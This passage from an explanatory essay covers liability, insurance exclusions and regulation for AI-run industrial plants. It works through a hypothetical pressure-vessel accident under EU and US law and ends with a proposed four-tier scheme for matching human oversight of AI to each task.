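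Under the directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even if someone else's mistake contributed to the damage, so the blocked relief valve would not reduce what the integrator owes.

**The model developer** could be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. It would probably argue that nobody can expect a general-purpose model to know the limit of a particular vessel, and that it had told users to check important facts. The neighbours would answer that the model should have reported the data sheet as missing. The directive is too new for courts to have settled such a dispute. If the developer is outside the EU, the neighbours may be able to claim from its EU importer or representative.

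Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used solely for business. It therefore covers at most €40 million of the €100 million loss, the part suffered by the injured workers and the neighbours. The owner of a damaged warehouse next door would have to rely on national law, which often means proving that somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

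US law would divide the losses differently. Injured workers usually receive fixed compensation through their employer and can't sue the employer, but they can sue its suppliers. The warehouse owner could usually bring a product-liability claim for damage to the building if the court accepts that the AI system is a product. Courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but that ruling came early in the case and concerned a consumer app.

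Voluntary guidance can also matter in a US negligence case. The Mondaq legal article *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that a non-binding NIST draft on AI security will become a possible benchmark for judging whether a company took reasonable care. A plant that ignored CISA's advice could likewise be accused of negligence after an accident.

### What if the insurer refuses?

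Most companies expect **the insurer** to pay for damage to outsiders. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using text from Verisk, which writes policy wording that many of them use. One version removes cover for injuries and property damage that arise from generative AI, defined as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text or code. The exclusions are optional, so a company has to read its own policy to learn whether it is covered.

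A language-model agent easily fits that definition, but a learned controller that only outputs valve positions may not. The same insurer could therefore cover an accident at one plant and refuse to cover a similar accident at another. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for some policies that cover managers and professional services. It applies to almost any use of AI.

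Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI. They can absorb the loss from one burst pressure vessel, but a fault in a widely used model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once, and there is little accident history to help them set a price. Some still sell cover for AI, including the German company Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

An exclusion could leave outsiders without full compensation. Suppose the operator in the example is a separate company with €15 million left after the accident, and the neighbours and nearby businesses claim €55 million from it. A large enough liability policy would cover their claims in full. Without one, the operator could pay only about 27% of what they claim. The neighbours could pursue the integrator and the developer for the rest, but the businesses would have a harder case.

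A regulator could require AI-run plants to carry insurance for damage the AI causes, much as most countries require drivers to insure their cars. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect safeguards before an accident. But if no insurer offered affordable cover, the requirement would in effect ban AI-run plants.

### Do rules make plants safer?

Some rules block machines that might be safer than people. A US regulation requires the driver of a stopped lorry to put warning triangles on the road, which a driverless lorry can't do. In late 2024 regulators refused to let the developer Aurora use flashing lights on the cab instead, and granted a temporary waiver only in October 2025. If a machine would prevent two deaths a year, each year of delay means two more deaths, although nobody can identify the people who would have been saved.

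This objection is strongest against rules that were written for human operators, or that require a machine to be perfect when the people it would replace are far from it. It is weaker where nobody has shown that the machine is safer. There is some evidence that driverless trucks are safer on closed sites, but language-model agents have no comparable record in plants.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, argue that the larger problem is too few safeguards. They compare the adoption of AI to the experience of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber attacks ever since. Their warning rests on this analogy, because AI has not yet caused a comparable record of damage. They want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. It would already be expensive for a plant that has dismissed the staff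 who could run it by hand.

Voluntary guidance leaves the choice to the company that saves money by ignoring it. People who live near a plant bear part of the risk, but they can't negotiate the contract or check whether the plant has a fallback. Liability compensates them only after an accident, and only if somebody can pay. Binding rules can protect them earlier, but rules that specify a technology can go out of date quickly. The SEC partly avoids this problem by requiring limits on every automated order without specifying how a firm should trade.

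### A proposal for dividing authority

Sharma and Pursiainen propose to match the form of human oversight to each task, instead of choosing one for a whole plant. They describe four:

| Form of oversight | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing routine, but they design the limits and fallback | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| On the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Steady operation, predictive maintenance |
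| In the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring a service after a failure |
| In command | Set goals, limits and the point at which people take over | A large blackout or a cyber attack |

The first two correspond to bounded control and the third to approval. In the fourth, people decide what the AI may do at all. This matters most when events go beyond anything in the AI's training data. A power company might use all four on the same day.

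The proposal corrects a weakness in any general demand for a human in the loop. Nobody can approve a grid adjustment that has to happen within milliseconds, so requiring approval would make the grid less safe. The December 2025 guidance partly allows for this problem by asking companies to limit unsupervised control rather than abolish it.

The hard part is deciding when to change from one form to another. An AI that does not recognise a new kind of emergency may carry on as normal. People may be slow to notice, and Sharma and Pursiainen accept that stress and too much information also impair human judgement in a crisis. They recommend simulations and exercises, but base the proposal on earlier research, laws and standards, and have not tested it in a plant.

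Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomy blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. If a plant records who chose the form of oversight for each task and who set its limits, a court deciding liability for an accident would at least know whose decisions to examine.
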